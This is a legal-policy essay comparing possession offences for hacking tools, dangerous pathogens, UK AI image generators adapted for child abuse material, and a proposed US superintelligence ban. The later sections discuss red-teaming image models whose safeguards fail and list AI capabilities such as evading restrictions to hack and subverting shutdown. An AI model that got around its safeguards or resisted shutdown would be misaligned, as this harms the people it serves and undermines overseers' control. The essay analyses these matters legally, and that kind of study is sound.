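### Comparing the three remedies

Legislators can protect lawful users of hacking tools by limiting the offence to tools made for crime, requiring criminal intent, or providing a defence for good-faith research.

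| Remedy | What has to be shown | Who bears the burden | Lawful users still at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the tool | The maker intended it for crime, and this is visible from outside | Prosecution | Defenders who need software that criminals made |
| Intent of the holder | This person intended a computer crime or, in some offences, expected one | Prosecution | Researchers who test without permission, and people who publish tools |
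| Defence for good-faith research | The person had an acceptable reason and met any conditions | Defendant must at least produce evidence, and may have to prove the defence | Researchers who fail a condition or kept no records |

Requiring that a tool have a criminal purpose gives the most certainty to people who use common tools, because their state of mind never becomes an issue. The possession offence then does not cover a hacker who uses only legitimate software, but this seems a minor drawback, since the police can still charge him with the break-in or attempted break-in. An intent requirement protects penetration testers who need real malicious software. Germany requires both, which works well for anyone who has a client's permission.

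A researcher who has no permission can rely only on a defence, so it matters a good deal who bears the burden of proof. The approach in section 58, where the defendant produces evidence and the prosecutor must rebut it, seems better than making every defendant prove good faith. That requirement would repeat the difficulty that Washington State created for Shannon Blake, who had to prove she did not know about the drugs in her jeans. A genuine researcher can usually produce emails to the system's owner or notes of what she did. Criminals can also claim to have been doing research, as ministers fear, but a thief who copied a customer database and offered it for sale will find it hard to produce anything that a prosecutor could not easily rebut.

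Ministers can also authorise particular testers in advance, an approach the UK has adopted for AI image generators. This gives those testers more certainty than any defence, but it does not help people unknown to officials.

### Prosecutions and reported fears

Courts have convicted people who said they were acting in good faith. In 2005 an English magistrates' court convicted Daniel Cuthbert, a security consultant. He had donated to a tsunami appeal and then tested its website because he feared it was fraudulent. The judge accepted that Cuthbert had meant no harm but fined him £400. In January 2024 a court in Jülich, Germany, fined a programmer €3,000 for using a password he had found in a company's software to look at its database, which exposed many customers' data.

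Both cases concerned unauthorised access, not the possession or supply of a tool. The researchers who criticised section 202c mostly feared prosecution over their tools, and the court held in 2009 that the law did not cover them. The magazine's complaint against the IT security agency was only an accusation, which anyone can make. The known cases are therefore stronger evidence for a defence to the access offences than for the claim that defenders are routinely convicted of tool offences.

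People may still give up useful work because they fear prosecution. After section 202c passed, the German developer of KisMAC, a program for testing wireless networks, stopped working on it and blamed the new law. In 2015 Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo, and the organiser blamed the Wassenaar rules. The Record reports a claim by industry bodies that some British firms route sensitive research through other countries. It also describes a researcher who told a senior police officer that he had accessed a criminal's network during an investigation. The officer told him not to worry, because prosecutors would consider the public interest, but that assurance probably wouldn't satisfy an insurer.

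Surveys suggest that the fear is widespread, but they are weak evidence of how much research it prevents. In 2016 a working group convened by the US Commerce Department found that 60% of the researchers it surveyed cited the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a vendor to disclose a flaw. The respondents were volunteers, and what people say they might do is a poor guide to their behaviour. The British CyberUp Campaign invited people to take its 2024 survey so that ministers would be "convinced of the necessity of this update", an appeal likely to have attracted people who already agreed.

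A better study would compare how many vulnerabilities researchers reported before and after a law such as section 202c took effect, both in Germany and in similar countries without such a law. It would still miss some of the loss, because a researcher who decides not to look for a flaw leaves no record of that decision. The existing evidence suggests that these laws probably deter some defensive work, but it is not enough to estimate how much.

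## Dangerous pathogens and the scientists who hold them

Someone who steals a culture of plague bacteria could do far more harm than someone who steals a hacking tool. Yet most people who keep such cultures are scientists, many of them working on treatments and vaccines. A law restricting possession of pathogens therefore has a stronger justification than most possession laws, but it can also obstruct more valuable work.

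For a long time the United States had no such law. In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man who had trained in microbiology and was linked to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, ordered freeze-dried plague bacteria from a supplier. He had faxed the supplier false information on a fake letterhead to pass his home off as a laboratory. Staff there became suspicious when he phoned to complain about the delivery and described his planned experiments. Police found three unopened vials in the glove compartment of his car. Stephen Morse of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), who co-chaired the committee that worked out the government's response, writes in *Pathogen Security* (2015) that no law prohibited Harris from acquiring the bacteria and that he eventually pleaded guilty to wire fraud.

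That response covered only transfers. From April 1997, laboratories had to register with the CDC if they shipped or received certain pathogens. When someone mailed anthrax spores to several Americans in 2001, the FBI asked the CDC which laboratories had the bacterium. The CDC's list was probably incomplete, because a laboratory that had kept its old stock did not have to register. Congress then made possession itself a crime, through the USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 and the Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of June 2002.

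### Purpose and status in the American offences

Section 175(a) of Title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime to possess a biological agent for use as a weapon, which includes possessing it for anything other than research, protection or another peaceful purpose. Section 175(b), which Congress added in 2001, makes it a crime to knowingly possess an agent "of a type or in a quantity" that no such purpose reasonably justifies in the circumstances.

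The Congressional Research Service's *Biological and Chemical Weapons* describes section 175(b) as the broader prohibition. Prosecutors must show what the holder wanted the agent for under section 175(a), but under section 175(b) they can succeed by showing that no peaceful purpose would explain what he had. A would-be poisoner who told nobody about his plans might therefore escape the first charge but not the second.

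Prosecutors presumably have to prove that the defendant had no justification, since that is part of the definition of the crime. This is better for defendants than the UK's Explosive Substances Act, which makes them prove a lawful purpose. But the justification must be reasonable, so a sincere amateur could be guilty if a jury thought he had far more material than his hobby required.

One part of section 175b bars nine categories of "restricted person" from possessing select agents, the pathogens and toxins that the government lists as severe threats. These categories include people with a conviction or pending indictment for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, users of illegal drugs, anyone who has been committed to a mental institution, and most nationals of countries that the State Department has designated as sponsors of terrorism. Research is no defence, so a doctoral student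 from one of those countries commits a crime if she keeps a listed bacterium to develop a vaccine, unless she is a permanent resident or is doing authorised government work. Markus Dubber complained that New York's gun laws punish both being a certain kind of person and being in possession, and his complaint applies to this offence too.

The penalty applies to anyone who "knowingly violates" the ban. The Supreme Court interpreted the same words in Hamid Rehaif's gun case, so prosecutors would probably have to prove that the student knew she belonged to a barred category.

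Another part of section 175b covers people who knowingly have a select agent without the required registration. This offence also depends on a person's status, though most professional scientists can change theirs by registering. A professor who keeps plague samples for legitimate research and forgets to register them appears to be guilty. She would have to know that the samples contained plague, but a court might decide that she did not have to know they were unregistered, as the Supreme Court decided about hand grenades in 1971.

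| Offence | What makes possession criminal | Does a peaceful purpose help? | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 175(a) | Having the agent for use as a weapon | Yes | Life |
| Section 175(b) | No peaceful purpose reasonably justifies the type or quantity | Yes | 10 years |
| Section 175b, restricted persons | The holder belongs to a barred category | No | 10 years |
| Section 175b, unregistered holders | The holder has not registered | No | 5 years |
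| Section 175c, smallpox virus | The holder lacks the health department's authority | No | Life (minimum 25 years) |

Sections 175(b) and 175b exclude agents in their natural environment. Morse points out that without this exclusion, a landowner might have been in legal trouble if a plague-infected rodent lived on his property. The exclusion ends once someone cultures the bacteria or extracts them from their source.

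A list of named pathogens avoids the difficulty New York had with its wrist-flick test, because a laboratory can identify a bacterium. But a list can leave gaps. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a law article from April 2026, criticises the select agent rules for covering only whole genomes and not shorter sequences that may also be of concern. When regulators add a pathogen to the list, as they did with the SARS virus in 2013, laboratories that already have samples must register or stop keeping them, although the samples have not changed.

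### Thomas Butler's plague samples

Thomas Butler was chief of infectious diseases at a Texas Tech University medical centre in Lubbock. In 2001 and 2002 he studied plague in Tanzania, reportedly with encouragement from the CDC, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the US Army. He cultured samples there and brought them home.

On 13 January 2003 he reported that 30 vials were missing from his laboratory. FBI agents arrived within hours, and he eventually told them he had destroyed the vials by accident. Four days before his report, the university had written to him about an investigation into his contracts with drug companies. It suspected he had arranged for the companies to pay him money that should have gone to the university.

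The first indictment contained 15 charges, mostly about moving the bacteria and lying to the FBI. Prosecutors later added 54 charges about Butler's contracts with the drug companies and the FDA. The Fifth Circuit's *United States of America v. Thomas Campbell Butler* (2005) gives the jury's verdicts.

| Charges | Convictions | Acquittals |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts: theft, fraud and embezzlement | 44 | 10 |
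| Transporting, exporting and labelling plague samples | 3 | 9 |
| Lying to the FBI | 0 | 2 |
| Tax | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 47 | 22 |

None of these charges was for possession. The three plague convictions all concerned a parcel Butler sent back to Tanzania. He exported the bacteria without a licence, broke the rules on transporting hazardous materials, and described the contents on the shipping form as "laboratory materials". The jury acquitted him of illegally bringing the samples into the United States.

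The prosecution presented Butler as a man who knew the rules and ignored them. The Washington Times (2003) reported an FBI agent's testimony that Butler had taken plague samples on passenger flights in a foot locker. When the agent asked what might happen if the samples broke, Butler replied that it "could lead to serious illness or death". He told the agent that he had never heard of any hazardous materials laws. This was hard to believe, because he had properly shipped infectious or other dangerous goods more than 30 times in the 1990s and had a CDC document in his office that said plague exports needed a permit.

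At sentencing, Butler told the U.S. District Court that the bacteria belonged to the Tanzanian government, that he had agreed to return them after testing, and that they had arrived safely. The judge sentenced him to two years in prison, a $15,000 fine and $38,675 in restitution to the university. Butler gave up his medical licence, according to an archive kept by the Federation of American Scientists. The Fifth Circuit upheld his convictions, and the Supreme Court refused to hear the case in May 2006. By then Butler had served 19 months and was looking for a scientific job in the United States or Europe, according to Miller's *Supreme Court won't hear Butler case*.

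Section 175(b) was in force, but a possession charge under it would have been hard to prove because government agencies had encouraged the research, which suggested that the samples had a peaceful purpose. The new registration rules did not replace the old ones until February 2003, a few weeks after he reported the vials missing. The purpose test may therefore have protected him from a possession charge, but it did not protect him from the charges about shipping and contracts.

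Critics may see the added charges as prosecutors looking for any charge they could win, since the jury rejected 12 of the original 15. The Fifth Circuit thought it was fair to try all the charges together, partly because some of the hidden contracts were for plague research. The evidence of fraud was also substantial. The university had sent Butler six memos telling him not to sign such contracts himself. He is a poor example of a scientist convicted for doing research, although the investigation began with his report about the vials.

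### Steve Kurtz's bacteria

Steve Kurtz, an art professor at the University at Buffalo, used bacteria in his work with the Critical Art Ensemble, a group that makes art about science and politics. In 2004 his wife died of heart failure at their home. Beebe and Herbeck (2008) report in *UB art professor Steven Kurtz cleared of federal charges* that her death led to an investigation into whether he was a terrorist, because he kept bacteria.

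In June 2004 prosecutors charged Kurtz with two counts of mail fraud and two of wire fraud, not with terrorism or possession, over how he had obtained bacteria from Robert Ferrell, a genetics professor at the University of Pittsburgh. The bacteria were harmless and worth $256, according to Howard (2008), in *Charges Against Steve Kurtz Dismissed*. Opinio Juris' *The Collapse of the “Bioterror” Case Against Dr. Steven Kurtz* (2008) reports that the maximum penalty was 20 years, up from five.

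On 21 April 2008 Judge Richard Arcara dismissed the indictment as "insufficient on its face". Kurtz's supporters explained in eipcp's *Artist cleared of all charges in precedent-setting case* (2008) that he would not have committed a crime even if everything in the indictment had been true. The government did not appeal.

Ferrell had already pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour to avoid a long trial. He was seriously ill when prosecutors indicted him, and he had three strokes during the case. Kurtz rejected any plea deal and was cleared after four years. Ferrell's plea fits William Stuntz's account of how prosecutors can use a severe charge to win a weak case.

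Section 175(b) applies to any biological agent, listed or not, so the harmlessness of the bacteria did not automatically rule out a charge. But prosecutors would have had difficulty persuading a jury that nobody could reasonably want harmless bacteria for an exhibition about biotechnology. They charged fraud instead, as prosecutors had done with Harris before possession was a crime. Even a good test of purpose in a possession law does not stop officials from using other laws against someone they suspect.

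### Anthrax and Ebola research after the laws

Two well-known prosecutions are little evidence of how the laws affected ordinary laboratories. *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) looked for those effects by comparing American research on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002. It counted papers, authors, new authors and collaborations between institutions, and calculated the number of papers per million dollars of federal funding. For comparison, it used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium not on the list.

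The field grew after 2002, with more papers, new authors and more collaboration between institutions. CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act* (2010) notes that American scientists did not leave in large numbers, though some people had predicted they would. However, authors came and went more quickly than in *Klebsiella* research. Some of the newcomers who soon left may have been graduate students who changed fields after finishing their degrees.

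Collaboration with foreign scientists grew in Ebola research. In anthrax research it shrank, but only in work that did not involve possessing live, virulent bacteria. The possession rules should have most affected the people who had the dangerous material, so it would be odd if the rules caused this decline. Perhaps some scientists avoided the subject altogether, or the decline had another cause.

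Cost changed the most. The table gives the averages Morse reports from the study and the increase in cost per paper calculated from them.

| Research subject | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Cost per paper multiplied by | Increase relative to *Klebsiella* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| *Klebsiella* | 26 | 17 | 1.5 | 1 |

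The cost of a *Klebsiella* paper rose by about half without any new possession rules, so part of the increase for anthrax and Ebola papers was probably unrelated to the laws. After adjusting for this, an anthrax paper still cost 3.7 times as much as before, and an Ebola paper 1.5 times as much.

It is hard to know how much of the remaining increase the laws caused. Funding for the regulated research rose after the 2001 attacks, and a field that suddenly receives a lot of money may publish fewer papers per dollar while it builds laboratories and trains people. Morse notes that the study did not account for the kind of research scientists were doing, the price of laboratory animals or the cost of animal experiments in high-security laboratories. He also mentions that universities were charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants, but this should have affected *Klebsiella* research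 too. The laws were the same for anthrax and Ebola, so the large difference between the two suggests that something else also mattered.

Even if the laws caused the whole increase, the study would not show how much of it came from the criminal penalties. Laboratories would still have had to pay for better security and more paperwork if Congress had enforced the rules only with fines.

In a survey of select agent researchers in 2004 and 2005, about 40% said they had spent research money on security upgrades, and over 20% said the rules affected their ability to collaborate. Researchers interviewed by Dias and colleagues said that their partnerships had survived but that transferring organisms had become slower and more tedious. A later set of case studies, *Opportunity cost case studies BSAT regulations and DURC policies* (2018), lists abandoned projects, lost training opportunities and institutions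 that can no longer do this research among the possible indirect effects. It also sets out the data needed to measure them, which suggests that nobody had yet done so properly.

### The case for the offences

The anthrax letters of 2001 infected 22 people and killed five. The US National Academies cite an estimate of more than $1 billion in direct economic damage. A larger attack could be much worse. *The economic impact of a bioterrorist attack* (Kaufmann, Meltzer and Schmid, 1997) modelled the release of anthrax over a suburb and estimated a cost of $26.2 billion for every 100,000 people exposed. When the possible harm is this great, it is easier to justify convicting some holders who would never have hurt anyone.

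But the letters are a weak argument for section 175b. Investigators concluded that the spores presumably came from a federal laboratory, and *Infectious bacteria as biological warfare agents*, a review from May 2026, describes the attack as a suspected insider crime. An insider with authorised access would not have broken the ban on restricted persons or the registration rule. Sections 175(a) and 175(b) would have applied once the insider kept spores for an attack, but they could have been used to prevent it only if someone had found out in time.

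The difficulty the FBI had in 2001 is a better justification for the registration offence. Investigators need to know who has a pathogen, and some laboratories might not tell them without the threat of punishment. A possession offence also applies to people who never deal with a supplier. Many select agents occur in nature, and someone with microbiological training could isolate them without leaving a purchase record. The offence may not prevent this, but it lets the police arrest the person before he uses the pathogen.

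The number of lawful holders is also small. At the end of 2012 the government had registered just over 400 facilities and approved about 13,000 people, including technicians and support staff. New York police made eight times that many possession arrests in 1998 alone. The FBI can check everyone who applies for access, and *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity* reports that each applicant submits fingerprints. Enforcement therefore does not depend on police searching strangers on the street. This removes much of the objection about selective policing, though the cases of Butler and Kurtz show how much discretion prosecutors still have.

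It is uncertain whether the laws have prevented any thefts. Laboratories sent the government 727 reports of losses and accidental releases between 2004 and 2010, and none involved a theft. The only confirmed loss was a fungus that disappeared during one of 3,412 transfers, and the FBI concluded that a shipping company had destroyed it. Good security may explain the absence of thefts, or very few people may have tried to steal anything.

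Even a strong case for controlling pathogens does not justify the same offence for all of them. In the 1997 model, an attack with the bacterium that causes brucellosis cost $477.7 million per 100,000 people exposed, less than 2% of the figure for anthrax. When Morse wrote in 2015, both bacteria were on the select agent list, and an unregistered holder of either faced the same maximum sentence of five years. By then, regulators had imposed stricter security rules for the 13 most dangerous agents, but Congress had set a heavier sentence only for smallpox.

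### What the purpose test leaves out

Section 175(b) seems well drafted for honest researchers. It allows a broad range of purposes and, unlike the leaked British plans for security researchers, does not require accreditation. Neither Butler nor Kurtz was charged under it, though the FBI investigated both men. Two cases cannot prove that the test works, but prosecutors may have avoided the charge because they knew they would lose.

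The registration offence gives honest researchers no such protection. In one survey that Morse cites, 93.4% of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these pathogens, but many worried that an accidental violation would damage their careers. Their concern is more persuasive than a complaint from people who oppose the rules altogether. Fear of prosecution could also make the rules less effective. The government relies on scientists to report missing samples, and anyone who remembers what happened after Butler reported his might delay reporting their own.

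Congress may not need to imprison people for failing to register. Anyone who has a dangerous pathogen without a peaceful purpose is already guilty under section 175(b). The registration offence therefore mainly covers people who had a good purpose and people whose bad purpose prosecutors cannot prove. The second group is the reason to keep the offence, since a terrorist with the right training could claim to be a researcher. But a university scientist can usually produce her grant, her notes and colleagues who knew about the work. Congress could punish her first failure to register with a civil fine and reserve prison for people who refuse to register after a warning or cannot produce any evidence of research.

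## AI image generators built to make child abuse material

In 2026 the UK Parliament passed a law against possessing any AI tool made or adapted to produce sexual images of children. Parent Zone's *New laws to clamp down on AI-generated sexual abuse* described Britain as the first country to take this step. The British offence depends mainly on what the tool is for, whereas American law on pathogens depends mostly on why a person has the pathogen or whether the government has approved that person.

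### The offence

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds an offence to the Sexual Offences Act 2003. A person commits it by making or adapting a thing "for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of" child sexual abuse images, or by possessing, supplying or offering to supply such a thing. A "thing" can be a program, information in electronic form or a service, so the offence can apply to a model on someone's laptop and to a website that runs the model for customers.

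The images do not have to show a real child. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland they include photographs, realistic fakes, and some drawings and cartoons. The Scottish version covers only photographs and realistic fakes.

The maximum sentence is five years in prison, whether the person made the tool, supplied it or only had it. In England and Wales, anyone sentenced to at least 12 months must also follow the notification rules for sex offenders. Company directors are guilty along with the company if they consented to the offence or connived at it. British companies can also commit the offence abroad.

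The prosecution has to prove that the defendant possessed the tool and that it was made or adapted to create child abuse material. It does not have to prove that he knew what the tool was. He has a defence if he proves that he did not know and had no cause to suspect. A person who did not know, but had cause to suspect, is therefore guilty. The defendant also has a defence if he proves that someone sent him the tool unasked and that he did not keep it for an unreasonable time.

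Other defences protect the intelligence services, people working for the online safety regulator Ofcom, and anyone who acts to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A website that stores users' files, such as one where people share open-weight models, does not commit the offence if it does not know that a file is an image generator and removes it promptly after finding out.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, but the offence was not yet in force in late August. The Act lets the Secretary of State choose the starting date in England and Wales, and the devolved authorities choose it in Scotland and Northern Ireland. People who already have one of these image generators will probably have to delete it before the offence takes effect. When the same Act's ban on possessing some kinds of violent pornography took effect, the Ministry of Justice treated possession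 as a continuing act, so the ban also covered images people had saved earlier, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Criminalises Possession of Certain Porn Images Today*.

### Made or adapted for use

A general image model may be able to produce illegal images if its safeguards fail or someone removes them, but it is not an image generator under the Act because nobody made or adapted it for that use. In a November 2025 debate recorded on Parallel Parliament, a minister said the offence was needed because "fine-tuned models" for making abuse images were still legal, although the images were not. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples to make it better at a particular task.

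English weapons law uses the same phrase. Under the Prevention of Crime Act 1953, an article is an offensive weapon if it is "made or adapted for use for causing injury to the person", or if the person carrying it intends to use it that way. A knuckleduster meets the first test, while an ordinary kitchen knife counts only if its carrier intends to hurt someone with it.

The image-generator offence has no equivalent of the second test. A man who downloads a general model to make abuse images is not yet guilty of this offence. He commits a different offence once he makes such an image.

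The wording changed slightly in Parliament. UK Parliament's *CPB Amendments for Lords Committee batch 2* counted adapting something into an image generator as making one, while the final text mentions making and adapting separately. The minister called the government's amendments minor drafting changes that did not affect the policy, in the Lords debate of 2 March reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026).

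The table compares the Act with a hypothetical law against possessing any model that can produce these images.

| What the person has | Purpose-based offence in the Act | Hypothetical capability-based offence |
|---|---|---|
| A general image model that can produce abuse images if its safeguards fail | Not covered | Covered |
| A model fine-tuned for lawful adult pornography that can also produce abuse images | Probably not covered | Covered |
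| A model fine-tuned to produce abuse images | Covered | Covered |
| A model that someone tried to adapt for this use, without success | Possibly covered | Not covered |

The hypothetical law would criminalize many artists, hobbyists and companies that use general models for other things and might not know they were breaking it. If someone discovered a new way around a popular model's safeguards, everyone with a copy would turn out to have a prohibited tool, although their copy had not changed. Courts would also have to decide how often a model must produce such an image to count as capable of it. New York had the same problem with gravity knives, and never settled how many attempts it could take to flick a knife open for it to count as one.

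The Act avoids these problems, but it makes a model's legal status depend on its history. Two models might produce the same images even though only one developer wanted them to, much as two identical programs can have a different legal status under Germany's section 202c. The hardest case is probably an adult pornography model whose developer removed every safeguard and knows that some users make images of children with it. The Act does not specify whose purpose counts or how a court should identify it. Prosecutors could point to the training images, the model's name and any instructions that came with it, but if these all concern adults, the developer's knowledge may not be enough.

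Some peers were more worried about general models than about adapted ones. An amendment to the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* would have required AI providers to assess the risk that people could use their services to make abuse images. According to its explanatory statement, people could still do this with general-purpose models, which the new offence did not cover. Such a duty seems to suit general models better than a possession offence does, because a provider can fix its safeguards, while someone who downloaded the model for ordinary use has done nothing wrong.

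### The case for punishing possession

The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* argues that offenders use these tools to make abuse images of real children, that the tools increase the amount of illegal material, and that fake images make it harder for investigators to identify victims. Turning a child's ordinary photographs into abuse images harms her even if nobody touched her. An investigator who spends a week searching for a child who does not exist also has a week less to search for real children.

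AI-generated abuse material seems to be increasing. Greenberg reports in *UK Gov Approves Testing of AI to Curb Child Sex Abuse Imagery* that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, dealt with 426 cases of it in roughly the first ten months of 2025, and that the charity said the number had doubled in a year. Some of the increase could come from better detection, and the figures do not show how many of the images came from adapted models.

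Making abuse images was already a crime, so the new offence matters mainly when the police find a tool without the images. Its owner may have deleted them, may not have made any yet, or may be a supplier who adapts models for other people and never makes images.

Simester and von Hirsch's objection to punishing people for choices they have not yet made is weaker here than for most possession offences, because a person who knowingly obtains a model adapted to produce abuse images has probably already decided to use it. Having such a model is therefore much stronger evidence of a harmful purpose than having a crowbar is of planning a burglary. If the model was trained on photographs of real victims, one could also argue that keeping it wrongs those victims, even if the holder never uses it.

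Parliament was more lenient about tools that make fake intimate images of adults. The section on *Purported intimate image generators* applies to people who make, adapt or supply them, and the government's summary of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* does not mention possession when it describes that offence. Punishing only suppliers would be less restrictive for abuse image generators too, but the police may have nobody to charge except the people who downloaded the model. Once a model is online, anyone who has it can copy it for almost nothing, and the original supplier may be abroad or impossible to identify.

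Seizing a model also has limited effect, because the owner may be able to download it again in minutes. The offence would therefore have to work mostly by deterring people or imprisoning those likely to make images.

### Testing a model without committing a crime

The obvious way for a developer to test whether its model can produce abuse images is to try to generate them, but if the safeguards fail, the tester has made an illegal image. This problem exists even for general models, because it comes from the older offences of making and possessing the images, not from the new offence of possessing the tool.

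The problem is worse when failures are rare. Suppose a model's safeguards fail once in every 1,000 attempts. A tester would need about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and she would make about three illegal images on average. She could check whether the model refuses the request and stop it before it generates anything, but that wouldn't test the filters meant to catch images after they are generated.

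CARE's *Government to allow testing of AI systems to prevent child sexual abuse* (2025) reported that existing law prevented developers from carrying out this testing. The Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) made a slightly weaker claim, that companies were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk". In either case, a careful lawyer would probably have advised a company against testing.

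In November 2025 the government proposed an amendment to let authorised people run these tests. The bill already allowed ministers to authorise tests for child abuse material, and the new version added extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. It also applied to text, since *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) cited advice on grooming techniques as an example of what testers could look for.

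The amendment became sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which let the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to a list of offences, including possession of an image generator. Testers may investigate whether someone made or adapted a tool to produce prohibited material. They may also investigate whether a tool could be used to produce it, which is the purpose that matters most to developers of general models.

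The Act does not restrict authorisation to particular professions. *Government launches effort to stop deep-fake child sexual abuse images at source*, in Today's Family Lawyer, reports that the government had AI developers and child protection organisations in mind. According to the memorandum, ministers could also authorise officials in the Home Office or other departments.

The regulations can attach conditions to an authorisation, allow ministers to change, suspend or withdraw it, and require testers to pay fees to cover the cost of running the scheme. They can also make it a crime to break a condition, with a fine as the maximum penalty. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, but ministers can then decide whom to authorise without asking Parliament again. The Home Office argued that the conditions would be technical and that ministers might need to update authorisations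 quickly.

Sections 111 and 112 came into force on 29 June 2026, which gives ministers a chance to set up the scheme before the image-generator possession offence takes effect. However, the sections only allow ministers to make regulations. Without regulations, a developer that started testing on 30 June would have had no more protection than before.

### Testing in the United States

American developers have a similar problem. Federal law covers many AI-generated abuse images as well as photographs of real children, and as of 2025 it had no general exception for people testing a model. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford University, has argued that this legal risk discourages companies from red-teaming their models for such material. She wants Congress to create a safe harbour to protect good-faith testers from liability.

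A narrow federal defence covers a person who has fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the authorities. It suits someone who comes across an image by accident much better than someone who sets out to make one. A tester could also easily exceed the limit. In the example of 3,000 attempts, she would have about a 58% chance of producing three or more illegal images, and that chance would be higher if she were better at finding failures.

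### How the drafting deals with the four criticisms

The objection that possession offences punish a status is weak here. Making, adapting and supplying an image generator are clearly acts, and the defence for unsolicited tools protects someone who receives one and promptly deletes it, much as the Model Penal Code would.

Innocent holders are only partly protected. The "made or adapted" test excludes people with general models, by far the largest group that a capability-based offence would have caught. But a hobbyist might download an archive of 500 image models, one of which has a vague name and was adapted to make abuse images. If the police found it, he would have to prove that he neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. His only evidence may be his own word and the fact that he never opened the file. Shannon Blake had the same difficulty with the drugs in her jeans, and the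 accusation against him would be even more damaging.

The narrow definition should also leave police and prosecutors with fewer people to choose from than New York's drug and knife laws did, though they will still have to decide how to treat doubtful cases such as the adult pornography model. A suspect facing five years in prison and registration as a sex offender may plead guilty to a lesser charge even if he has a good defence. The Act also lets border officers make travellers unlock their devices if they reasonably suspect the devices hold abuse images, and an officer searching for images may find a model.

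The drafting gives people who need these tools for their work more protection than it first appears to. A charity that examines an adapted model to block it can argue that it acted to prevent crime, even without authorisation. An academic studying how such models spread might be able to argue the same, but she would have to prove it in court. Elsewhere in the same Act, Parliament gave a broader defence to people with a "legitimate reason" for possession. In Scotland this applies even to written advice on abusing children. It is hard to see why an academic with a good reason to study an image generator should have less protection than one who studies a manual for using it.

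## Bills that would criminalize possessing superintelligent AI

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. Unlike Britain's law on image generators, which makes a model illegal because of what someone made or adapted it to do, the bill would make some AI systems illegal because of what they can do, whatever their developers intended. It would permanently ban superintelligence, which roughly means AI that is better than people at most intellectual work. It would also forbid anyone to possess less powerful systems with certain dangerous abilities. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

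### The definition of superintelligence

Sanders announced the bill on 3 September, and he and Casar introduced it almost three weeks later. OpenAI released its model Astra on the day of the announcement, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). That term usually means AI that can learn and apply knowledge of any subject at least as well as a typical person.

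*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar that accompanied the announcement, defined superintelligence so broadly that Astra might already have qualified if Brockman was right. When the sponsors introduced the bill, they described a narrower definition in a press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. A draft treaty from the previous year, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), has an even narrower definition.

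| Document | How the AI must compare with people | On what range of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors' summary, 3 September 2026 | Matches or exceeds them, or could easily be modified to | A broad range |
| Sponsors' press release, 23 September 2026 | Exceeds them | Most domains |
| Draft treaty, November 2025 | Substantially smarter | All cognitive tasks |

A system that is better than people in 60 of 100 fields and worse in the other 40 would probably be superintelligent under the press release's definition but not under the draft treaty's. A system that only equalled people in 40 fields might have met the first summary's definition but neither of the others.

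None of these definitions specifies which people an AI system should be compared with. A system may write better legal memos than the average adult but worse ones than a good lawyer. The Supreme Court solved a similar problem with concealable guns by imagining an average person. But an average person knows almost nothing about most specialised fields, so many existing systems would look superhuman on that test.

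The first summary's wording on easy modification resembles that of the federal machine gun law, which covers weapons that someone can "readily" restore to automatic fire. Such wording makes sense because a developer could otherwise train a dangerous model, add easily removed safeguards and claim that the model was legal. But the owner would then have to worry about what a more skilled person could make the model do, as well as what it does now.

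Both of the sponsors' definitions also cover a system that could disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government. Such a system might not be better than people at most things. An AI that could design and spread an unstoppable virus would be dangerous even if it were bad at unrelated tasks, such as writing poetry.

### The precursor clause

The word "possess" matters most in a separate provision of the bill, on precursors to superintelligence. Del Schlangen explains in Reason in November 2026 that the bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. The bill bars anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one of them.

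The first characteristic is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development. Another is the ability to get around restrictions to hack into computers. Casar has also said the bill would halt the capacity to develop biochemical weapons. The sponsors want a new federal department to supervise the removal of abilities such as subverting shutdown commands.

Each of the four verbs covers different people. The ban on deployment also applies inside a company, so a developer could not avoid it by using a model only for its own research. The ban on possession would apply to anyone with a copy of an open-weight model that had one of the characteristics. It might also apply to a cloud company that stored the copy for a customer, although under the Supreme Court's test in Tony Henderson's case, a court would have to ask whether the company had both the power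 and the intent to control the copy. Investors could be liable for funding a system they never possessed.

The press release mentions only developing and deploying superintelligence itself. But a superintelligent system would presumably have at least one of the six characteristics, so possessing it would also be illegal.

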